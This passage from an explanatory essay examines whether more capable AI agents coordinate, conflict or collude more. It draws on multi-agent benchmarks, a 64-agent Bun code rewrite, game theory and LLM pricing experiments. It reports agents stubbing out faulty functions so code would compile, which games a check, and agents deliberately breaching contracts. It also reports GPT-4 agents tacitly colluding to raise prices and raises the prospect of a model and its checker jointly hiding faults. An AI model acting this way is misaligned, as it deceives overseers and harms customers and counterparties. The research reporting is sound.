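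But the 45% threshold is a rough guide. Teams with a leader did worse than solo agents on all three sets of tasks where solo agents succeeded more than 45% of the time, but they showed a real gain on only one of the three sets below that level. Discussion among equals improved office work by 5.6%, even though solo agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The threshold also rests partly on small samples. Each combination ran on only 20 tasks in software repair and computer operation, so a lucky solo agent would make any team look worse than it was.

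Kim and colleagues then tried to predict each result from the model, the task and the team. A simple formula based on a model's intelligence score, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Adding measures of how the teams communicated, and interactions among all these factors, raised this only to 37.3%. However, the full formula picked the best design for 87% of unseen combinations, compared with 54% for a formula that used capability alone. Knowing a model's capability therefore helps much more in predicting how well its teams will do than in deciding how to organise them.

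Team performance rises steadily with stronger models, but this doesn't show that stronger models coordinate better. An agent that reads financial reports more accurately will improve a team even if it messages its teammates as before. Kim and colleagues held the design constant while changing the model, which is a fair way to measure total performance, but they didn't separately measure how well each model coordinated.

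Later models show no clear trend either. Pairs of GPT-5.5 agents nearly matched a solo agent in the CooperBench rerun, where they could see each other's files, but GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at Cat and Dog than the older GPT-5.2.

### How the size of a team matters

Adding agents has drawbacks as well as benefits. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text each agent processed in teams of agents building web applications. The amount per agent fell as teams grew to around eight agents, then rose.

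However, eight agents weren't necessarily the best choice. If one agent processes 100,000 words to build an application and eight agents process 20,000 each, the amount per agent falls by 80%, but the total rises by 60%. In the study, the total kept rising as teams grew beyond the most efficient range. An owner paying for all the text would want to know whether larger teams finished sooner or built better applications, which the amount of text per agent doesn't show.

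*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents and found that the effort of coordinating often cancels out the benefits of collaboration. This conclusion has a narrow base, since only two of the papers dealt mainly with coordination between agents. The review's broader finding is more relevant to the forecast. Agents that are good at separate skills are not reliably good at tasks that combine them, and the review cites evidence that making models larger doesn't simply close this gap. A model could therefore get better at writing clear messages and predicting a partner's beliefs without improving as much at using both skills during a long task.

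### Rewriting Bun with up to 64 agents

Agents have nevertheless completed very large jobs together. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate more than half a million lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The code was for Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript software. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and used about 50 workflows, which are automated sequences of steps that assign jobs to agents. At the busiest times, about 64 agents worked at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

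The new version passed all of Bun's automated tests, which contain more than a million checks, on six platforms before Sumner adopted it. The translation still introduced 19 known bugs, which Bun's developers have since fixed. The processing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model, so his employer benefits from the story. But outsiders can check some of it. Sumner says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) examined his own copy and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports the claim.

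Before the agents began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other agents. A workflow then examined how each part of the program used memory and recorded the results in a second shared document. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections.

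This gave the agents a convention in advance, so those translating different files didn't have to discuss how to express the same pattern. Sumner describes almost no conversation between agents apart from the reviewers' comments. They mostly passed work to each other through files, lists and saved changes.

The system also needed repairs once it was running:

| What went wrong | What Sumner did |
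|---|---|
| Agents sharing a folder ran commands that put aside or discarded one another's unfinished work | Banned those commands and divided the agents between four copies of the program |
| Agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins so that the program would compile | Told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long explanation |
| Tests used up the computer's memory and disk space | Set limits through the operating system, though the machine still crashed several times |

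The shared-folder problem appeared about two minutes after the full translation started. These agents could translate complicated code, but they didn't anticipate that a command meant to tidy up one agent's work would affect everyone else's. They had a common goal and could easily have written to each other. What they lacked was the realisation that they had something to coordinate. The second problem arose because the agents interpreted "get all the crates to compile" too literally. (Crates are the units into which Rust programs are divided.)

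In the next stage, Sumner prevented many collisions by assigning work to the agents from a list. Software listed about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling and grouped them by crate and file. The workflow divided these errors among the agents, so they didn't have to negotiate over who would fix what. The agents could not run the slow error check themselves while they worked, and reviewers examined the changes after the agents finished each crate.

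### Did the models or the structure do the coordinating?

Sumner's system did much of what the optimistic argument expects agents to do for themselves. A written guide supplied the conventions, the workflow assigned the work, and the compiler and tests showed whether the pieces fit together. Outside accounts credit much of the result to the engineering. Willison calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* starts its account of the method with the three hours of preparation.

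However, the model helped build the structure. Claude wrote the guide and the workflows, and edited them when Sumner asked. It also worked out how to break circular dependencies between parts of the program, which is the kind of planning a team leader does. Sumner chose the overall approach, watched the results for failures and decided how to fix them, but he didn't write every instruction. A weaker model might not have been able to turn his decisions into a working system.

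Translating an existing program was also unusually suitable for a large team. Each Zig file showed what the corresponding Rust file should do, so the agents didn't have to agree on a design. They could also work on most files in parallel, and the existing tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Writing a new program of the same size would require many more shared decisions. The project succeeded under conditions more like those of Kim and colleagues' financial tasks than their Minecraft tasks, although Sumner could use far more processing than their fixed budgets allowed.

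No comparison separates the effect of the model from the effect of the structure in the Bun project. That would require testing the same model without the guide and workflows, and a weaker model with them. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a planning test that offers a rough parallel, although it involves one agent at a time. The agent has to plan a trip that meets many requirements at once. GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time, later reasoning models about 10%, and a system that combined reasoning models with external checking programs about 65%. Better models helped, but adding external checks helped much more.

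Yadav and colleagues' experiment comes closer because they gave the same instructions to models of different ability. Spelling out the best policy raised DeepSeek-R1 from 46% to 82%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised GPT-4.1 mini only from 6% to 10%. Clear rules can make up for a model's poor judgement about how to cooperate, but not for its inability to carry out the task.

This suggests the forecast could also come true without models getting better at coordinating, if companies make miscoordination less common by building better workflows, shared records and automatic checks. Sumner credits Claude Code's built-in workflows with keeping the agents running, and says he would otherwise have had to write that software himself. As such tools improve, someone who measures only finished work might mistake better tools for better coordination by the models.

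The difference may not matter much to an owner running many agents on one job, but it matters more when agents belong to different owners. Sumner could ban a command for all 64 agents, make them follow one guide and stop the work when something went wrong. Two companies whose agents meet on a shared task may have no one with that authority, so their agents would have to notice the problem and agree on a rule themselves.

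## Why would the same abilities make conflict and collusion worse?

Agents that belong to different companies usually have different goals, and the optimistic forecast does not cover them. In a footnote to their claim about miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues write that in conflict and collusion, the "tension between the desired outcome and the agents' objectives" may lead to worse outcomes as general capabilities improve. The same improvement that helps agents reach a shared goal may take them further from the outcome people want when their own goals conflict with it.

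Hammond and colleagues say only that this may happen. They also describe several ways AI could settle disputes, some of which only capable agents could use.

### Reasoning further into a dilemma

Better reasoning can leave both suspects in a Prisoner's Dilemma worse off, because it doesn't change their incentive to confess. A suspect who misunderstands the game may stay silent by mistake. If both do, they each get a payoff of 3, but if both understand the game, they confess and get 1 each.

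In some games, each extra step of reasoning about the other player makes the outcome worse. One example is the Traveler's Dilemma, which *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test how language models behave when selfish choices hurt everyone. Two players each name an amount from $2 to $5. If they name the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower amount receives that amount plus $2, and the other player receives it minus $2. The table assumes that a player of theory-of-mind order 0 names $5.

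| Order of both players | Each expects the other to name | Each names | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No prediction | $5 | $5 |
| 1 | $5 | $4 | $4 |
| 2 | $4 | $3 | $3 |
| 3 | $3 | $2 | $2 |

Talking first would not help. After both promise to name $5, each can still gain a dollar by naming $4.

Understanding a partner can also destroy trust. In another of the games, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, both get 10, but the second can instead keep all 20, leaving the first with nothing. A first player who naively expects the second to share will invest, but one who realizes the second will keep everything won't, and both will get 4.

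Tewolde and colleagues told language models to maximise their own points in four games of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash took the selfish action nearly every time. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Some of this cooperation came from confused reasoning, as GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". One older model is weak evidence of a trend, and the small Qwen model was as selfish as the large ones. But the contrast is what we would expect if better models make fewer such mistakes.

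### How talk loses its content

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when interests diverge. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, and the receiver's choice affects both of them.

Suppose a department's agent knows how much money its project needs, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $1 million. A finance agent sets the budget. If the project needs m and the budget is y, in millions of dollars, the finance agent's payoff is −(y − m)², so it does best when the budget is exactly m. The department's agent has a payoff of −(y − m − b)², so it does best when the budget is m + b. The bias, b, measures how far their interests diverge.

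Let b be 1/20, or $50,000. The finance agent cannot take exact figures at face value, because a department that needed $400,000 would ask for $450,000. But the department can still send a rough message. In the most informative equilibrium, it says which of three ranges its need falls in, and the finance agent grants the midpoint of that range.

| What the project needs | Message | Budget |
|---|---|---|
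| Up to $133,000 | "Small" | $67,000 |
| $133,000 to $467,000 | "Medium" | $300,000 |
| Above $467,000 | "Large" | $733,000 |

The department now has no reason to lie. If it needs $120,000, it wants $170,000, which is closer to $67,000 than to $300,000, so it truthfully says "small". If it needs $150,000, it wants $200,000, which is closer to $300,000, so it says "medium".

For this to work, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, here $200,000. N ranges therefore take up more than a fraction 2bN(N − 1) of the available million. At b = 1/20, three ranges fit because they need more than $600,000, but four do not because they would need more than $1.2 million. When b reaches 1/4, even two ranges do not fit, and the finance agent should not believe anything the department says. The last column of the table below gives the typical gap between the budget and the true need (the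 square root of the average squared error).

| Bias | Most ranges possible | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | No limit | $0 |
| $10,000 | 7 | $57,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | $126,000 |
| $100,000 | 2 | $176,000 |
| $250,000 or more | 1 (no information) | $289,000 |

These limits would remain even if both agents had a perfect command of language and unlimited time, and the department's message would be no more precise. Better reasoning can even reduce how much information the message conveys. For example, a department's agent too simple to exaggerate would report $400,000, and a trusting finance agent would grant it.

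Better reasoning might help the agents choose among the model's equilibria. Some are less informative than others, and in the babbling equilibrium the messages convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender learns its information, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most ranges. Choosing that equilibrium is a coordination problem, which the optimistic forecast does cover. The model also leaves out later checks on the sender's claims and the value of a good reputation, both of which can keep real agents more honest than the model predicts.

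### Deals that fail because of private information

When two sides bargain, each has a reason to hide the worst deal it would accept. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when both lose something by fighting and could therefore both do better with a peaceful settlement. One of his answers is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

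Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A has an 80% chance of winning if it is strong and 50% if it is weak, and only A knows which it is. A strong A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and a weak A expects 50 − 10 = 40. B makes one offer. If it offers 70, A accepts either way and B keeps 30. If it offers 40, a weak A accepts and B keeps 60, but a strong A fights, which leaves B with an average of 20 − 10 = 10. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is strong, the low offer gives B an average of 47.5, more than the 30 from the high offer, so B makes the low offer and risks war. If A is strong, they fight, even though both would have done better with any settlement that gave A between 70 and 90.

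A strong A could say that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same because that could raise its offer from 40 to 70, so B learns nothing from the claim.

Hammond and colleagues also cite a 1983 theorem about trade by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and it is uncertain which of them values it more. No bargaining procedure can then guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values it more, unless someone subsidises the deal or forces them to take part. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, then under the best possible procedure they trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose about 16% of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones.

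This limit holds even for perfectly rational bargainers, so better reasoning alone cannot overcome it. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of ability. An agent that could read its counterpart's private information would escape the limit. If B could tell whether A was strong, it would always make an offer that A accepted. But A's agent would presumably be getting better at concealment and bluffing at the same time, and the theory doesn't establish which side would improve faster.

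### Keeping prices high

Better abilities can help colluding sellers more directly, because collusion depends on each seller expecting the other to notice a price cut and respond. In the earlier pricing example, a seller earns 10 a round if both keep prices high, 4 if both compete and 15 if it undercuts its rival. Suppose that after any price cut, both sellers charge low prices for good. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a seller values a dollar of profit in the next round compared with a dollar now. δ is lower for a seller that is impatient or may soon leave the market.

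A seller that always keeps its price high earns 10 in every round, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. One that undercuts earns 15 once and 4 from then on, which is worth 15 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping prices high is at least as good if

δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 4) = 5/11, or about 0.45.

In general, the threshold for δ is the undercutting profit minus the collusive profit, divided by the undercutting profit minus the competitive profit. The same formula applies to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With Axelrod's payoffs, two suspects who face the choice repeatedly can sustain silence if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if some combination of actions is better for every player than an equilibrium of the single game, repetition can sustain it whenever another round is likely enough. The theorem applies both to cooperation that a designer wants and to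 collusion.

The threshold is 5/11 if the rival responds in the next round. If a seller can undercut for T rounds before the rival reacts, the threshold rises to (5/11)^(1/T).

| Rounds before the rival reacts | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.92 |

Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 can keep prices high if each reacts to a price cut after one round, but not if reacting takes two. Software that checks a rival's prices every few minutes, when a manager might have checked every few weeks, can therefore make collusion possible where it used to fail.

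Better prediction also helps sellers collude in other ways. A seller that loses customers may not know whether its rival has secretly cut prices or demand has fallen. If it starts a price war after every bad week, collusion collapses even when no one has cheated, but if it never does, the rival can cheat. A seller that can tell these cases apart avoids both problems. The sellers also have to settle on the same high price without meeting, when many prices might work. This is a coordination problem, so agents that get better at solving such problems also get better at colluding.

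But better forecasts of demand can work against collusion. Suppose two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 foresee one exceptional week in which all profits will double. Undercutting in that week earns 30 and then 4 a week, worth 36 in total after discounting, while keeping prices high earns 20 and then 10 a week, worth 35, so each seller has a reason to undercut. Passing the threshold also doesn't make collusion inevitable, because always charging low prices is still an equilibrium.

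No threshold applies when colluding agents share a goal, as when a model and its checker both prefer that faults go unreported. Neither gains by betraying the other, so all the earlier reasons to expect capable agents to coordinate apply, and good communication leaves their developer worse off.

### How capable agents might avoid conflict

The agents discussed so far play a fixed game, but more capable agents may be able to change it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search a much larger range of possible deals, monitor whether the parties keep to them, and act as mediators. They could also help agents make credible commitments, which bind an agent to a course of action in a way that others believe.

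In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple contract is enough to make silence the better choice for each suspect, whatever the other does. Suppose that a suspect who confesses must pay 3 to one who stays silent. Against a silent partner, confessing earns 5 − 3 = 2 and silence earns 3. Against a partner who confesses, confessing earns 1 and silence earns 0 + 3 = 3.

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and several other arrangements by having the same models play all four games with one another. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a contract or a plan for the mediator to follow, and the agents voted on the proposals. In the table, 0 means everyone acted selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

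| Arrangement | Average result | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partner each round, with a full history of past dealings | 0.23 | Not tested |
| New partner each round, with only the partner's own past dealings | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

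Repetition, a mediator, a contract or a full enough history can each sustain complete cooperation in theory, but the models made far better use of contracts than of reputations. More information about a partner's past made them slightly less cooperative. Competition between models made cooperation rarer without any of these arrangements and nearly universal with one, which supports the view that capable, selfish agents can cooperate if the rules reward it. The more skilled models also took more of the gains. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1, meaning it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45.

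Automatic enforcement by software was essential to these contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested customer and supplier agents that were free to break their agreements. The customers did at least as well as a cooperative benchmark agent, but only by breaking their agreements often. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classified 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. One supplier, running on Claude Opus 5, stopped work once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. Hard terms alone don't explain the breaches, because agents complied no better when the chance of being able to satisfy the contract rose from 55% to 95%.

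The form of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the right colour for each move. One player had plenty of red chips and the other plenty of blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Six models broke 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. When software enforced a contract that named the exact squares each player would pay for, the pair's joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

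On boards where only one player needed help, the contract raised that player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's score, so the stronger player had little reason to sign. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the exact contract, and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted during the game. Agents with the ordinary-language contract made fewer further trades, often because they mistakenly thought it already covered what they needed. The models were modest by late 2026 standards, and most played each board only once.

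### Agents that can inspect one another

Software can also be transparent in ways that people cannot. Suppose each suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma sends a program to play, and each program can read the other's code. Both suspects send a program that stays silent if the other program is identical to itself and confesses otherwise. Both programs stay silent, and each suspect gets 3. If one suspect sends a different program, the other program confesses and that suspect gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

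The idea is decades old, but Hammond and colleagues report that it has no practical applications yet. Two programs written for the same purpose but worded differently would fail to recognise each other, and a large language model is much harder to read than a few lines of code. Agents might instead run copies of each other to see how the other would act. Either method would also help two sellers collude, since they could use matching programs to keep prices high even if they met only once.

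Copies of one model might cooperate without any inspection. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does. Some decision theorists accept this argument. On this view, a suspect's silence is evidence that the other will stay silent too, in which case each gets 3 instead of 1. Critics reply that one suspect's choice does not cause the other's, so each still does better by confessing.

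Transparency could also prevent the war between A and B. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second family of models, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. If a strong A could prove its strength, B would offer 70. A weak A's silence would then reveal its weakness, so B would offer 40, and there would be no war in either case. But *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that, in some equilibria, an agent that can provide proof is worse off than if it could not. For instance, if a buyer can prove how much it values a product, a seller may treat its refusal to do so as a sign that it would pay a high price. Hammond and colleagues describe a possible protection in which agents reveal information only on the condition that the other side won't use it to make them worse off.

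An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the files afterwards. A commitment can also be too rigid. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because people had little chance to intervene, but this would also have made a false alarm disastrous.

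### When bargainers disagree about what is fair

The line between miscoordination and conflict is less clear than the footnote suggests. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. Both want a deal, but they want different deals. Suppose that two companies' agents must choose the same plan:

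| | Agent 2: plan X | Agent 2: plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: plan X** | 4, 1 (equilibrium) | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: plan Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

Neither agent can gain from a mismatch, but reasonable standards of fairness recommend different plans. Plan X has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4. Plan Y gives the worse-off agent more, 2 instead of 1. If the agents choose between the plans by tossing a coin that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of their average payoffs, a third well-known standard. The standards would agree in a symmetric game, with payoffs of 3 and 2 under one plan and 2 and 3 under the other, because every impartial standard accepts the coin toss there.

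Stastny and colleagues trained simple reinforcement learning agents separately and then paired them. In the usual dilemmas, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents generally cooperated with unfamiliar partners. In the asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse when both had learned the same standard and much worse when they had learned different ones. In one game, an agent mistook its partner's attempt at a fair outcome for cheating and punished it.

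Better communication and reasoning could help here, because an agent that recognises a different standard of fairness can discuss it instead of retaliating. Rabin's result suggests that, with enough rounds of talk, agent 1 should expect a payoff of at least 2 and agent 2 at least 1. Stastny and colleagues tried something similar by giving each agent a set of acceptable standards and letting it switch when it noticed a disagreement. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had no standard in common. The agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which would make coordination much easier than in most real negotiations.

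However, an agent that accepts either standard can be exploited, because it will follow whichever one its partner insists on. If agent 1 is flexible and agent 2 will only accept plan Y, they choose plan Y and agent 1 gets 2 instead of 4. An owner who expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing.

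## Do more capable agents conflict and collude more?

In theory, better reasoning could make conflict either more or less likely, so the answer has to come from experiments. In one of the earliest with language models, the more capable models did better. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In one version, they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, all the catches become public, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

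If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. The lake can refill the following month only if the five catch at most 30 tons in total, or 6 each. If they each catch 6, the greedy agent gets 26 tons over the two months and the others get 16 each, compared with 20 each if nobody had overfished. But if all five take 20 in the first month, the lake is empty.

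Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each 15 times. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the whole year in 8 runs (53%), Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B never did, and usually exhausted the resource in the first month. With so few runs, the differences between the top three could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the models that always failed is too large to be.

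Many of the failures seem to have been mistakes. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the resource shrank, the average run lasted about four months longer. A selfish agent could have used the same information to take more than its share, but these agents generally used it to take less.

Discussion also helped. When the researchers reran four of the better models without the monthly discussion, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. In most discussions, the agents had agreed on a limit that the resource could sustain. These agreements were not binding, but the catches were public and the agents met every month, so anyone who broke an agreement had to face the others. The agreements were still fragile. When a new agent with instructions to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share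 of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

Skill and restraint are less closely linked in newer models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4.1, in shared-resource games where some agents could have power over others. GPT-4o and o3 did well in the game and on tests of the reasoning it required. But GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on several of the same tests and still ran out of resources sooner. GovSim's weakest models may have failed because they could not work out how much they could fish without depleting the lake, but for models that can work this out, restraint must depend on something else.

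### Reasoning models and public goods

Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models are better at mathematics and programming, but several have cooperated less in public-goods games. In these games, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common fund, which grows and is then split equally among all players, including those who put in nothing.

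*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a game where four players can contribute points to a fund, which is doubled and split equally. If all four put in 100 points, each gets back 200. A player who keeps its 100 while the other three contribute ends up with 250. The paper ran each model 100 times in a single-round version of this game and in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

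| Model without reasoning | Version with reasoning | Public goods | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same model with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

The versions in most rows differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also compared GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning. It contributed 96% of the time without the steps and 33% of the time with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest. The drop may therefore partly reflect what GPT-4o associates with careful decision-making.

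Contributing nothing is also the best choice for a selfish player in a single round, so o1 may just have understood the game. Its results over ten rounds are harder to defend. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned. GPT-4o agents contributed less as the rounds went by, while o1 agents contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. This is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, because every player could have earned more.

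In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a 15-round game in which they could enforce cooperation but could not talk. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared fund, which grew by 60%. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the receiver 1, while a punishment cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from its target. Each agent also received a second 20 tokens per round, so it earned 40 per round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everyone contributed everything.

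| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

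All the reasoning models contributed less than the other models. People contributed an average of 18.3 tokens in the experiment that inspired this one. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The instructions gave the agents no goal, so the goal of maximizing its own payoff came from o1-mini.

But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, which doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning makes models selfish. Its earnings still fell. With contributions of 12.6 tokens, each agent should have earned about 47.5 tokens per round, but earned 37. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, so the agents apparently lost much of what they had gained by punishing each other. The high-reasoning figures come from a single run, which could be unusual.

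Other results go against the trend. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) had models share a resource. Under generous conditions, DeepSeek-R1 outlasted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, although it never contributed in Li and Shirado's game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained cooperative when it reasoned. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested were nearly always selfish in one-off dilemmas, but they had been instructed to maximise their own points.

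### Language models that set prices

To collude, sellers must each give up an immediate gain to protect a shared one, which is the kind of problem o1 failed to solve. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would do this without being asked. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them that their rival was a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

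In competitive equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47 and earn about 22.3 per round. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge 1.92 and each firm would earn about 33.8. If both charged 1.92 and one then cut its price to 1.60, that firm would earn about 40 and its rival about 17, according to the experiment's demand formula, so each has a good reason to undercut the other.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated the instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability. The other said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales, information GPT-4 already had.

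| Sellers | Average price, last 50 rounds | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, instructions mention lower prices | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, instructions stress profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4, instructions stress profitability | Higher than 1.69, sometimes above 1.92 | Close to 33.8 |
| One owner of both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Both versions led GPT-4 to charge customers more than the competitive price. One led to substantial collusion, and the other, worded slightly differently, led to nearly the maximum profit. Wording also mattered in auctions with two bidders. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid far below the item's value, and their profit averaged 11.5% of that value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

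However, firms may not want the instructions that produce the most collusion. When the two firms used different instructions, the firm whose instructions mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more. Each firm therefore has some reason to choose the more competitive instructions, and if both do, prices fall.

The evidence on capability is mixed. A model needs some competence to collude in this way. When each model set prices for a single firm with no competitor, GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs, while GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant and Llama 2 never did. Fish and colleagues also cite a study of human managers in which the more cognitively skilled preferred to keep prices high, while the less skilled started more price wars. But in February 2026, after two years of progress in models, they gave GPT-5.2 the instructions that had brought GPT-4 close to the maximum profit,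 and it gained only about 43% of the possible extra profit. The agents' memory also worked differently by then, so the model may not be the only reason for the change.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers more systematically, using openly available models. Identical agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one agent was less patient than the other, which fits the theory that sellers must value future profits enough to resist undercutting each other for collusion to last. It was 7% when one agent had more data than the other. Adding more sellers broke up collusion, as did pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm. Pairing a larger language model (32 billion parameters) with a smaller one (14 billion) did not. One model led on price and the other followed, which made collusion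 more stable.

Telling agents to be less patient may not work as well as these results suggest. Fish and colleagues changed their more competitive instructions to tell both agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Prices barely changed, and the agents wrote about avoiding price wars more often. The researchers speculate that even an instruction to care less about the future made the agents think about it more.

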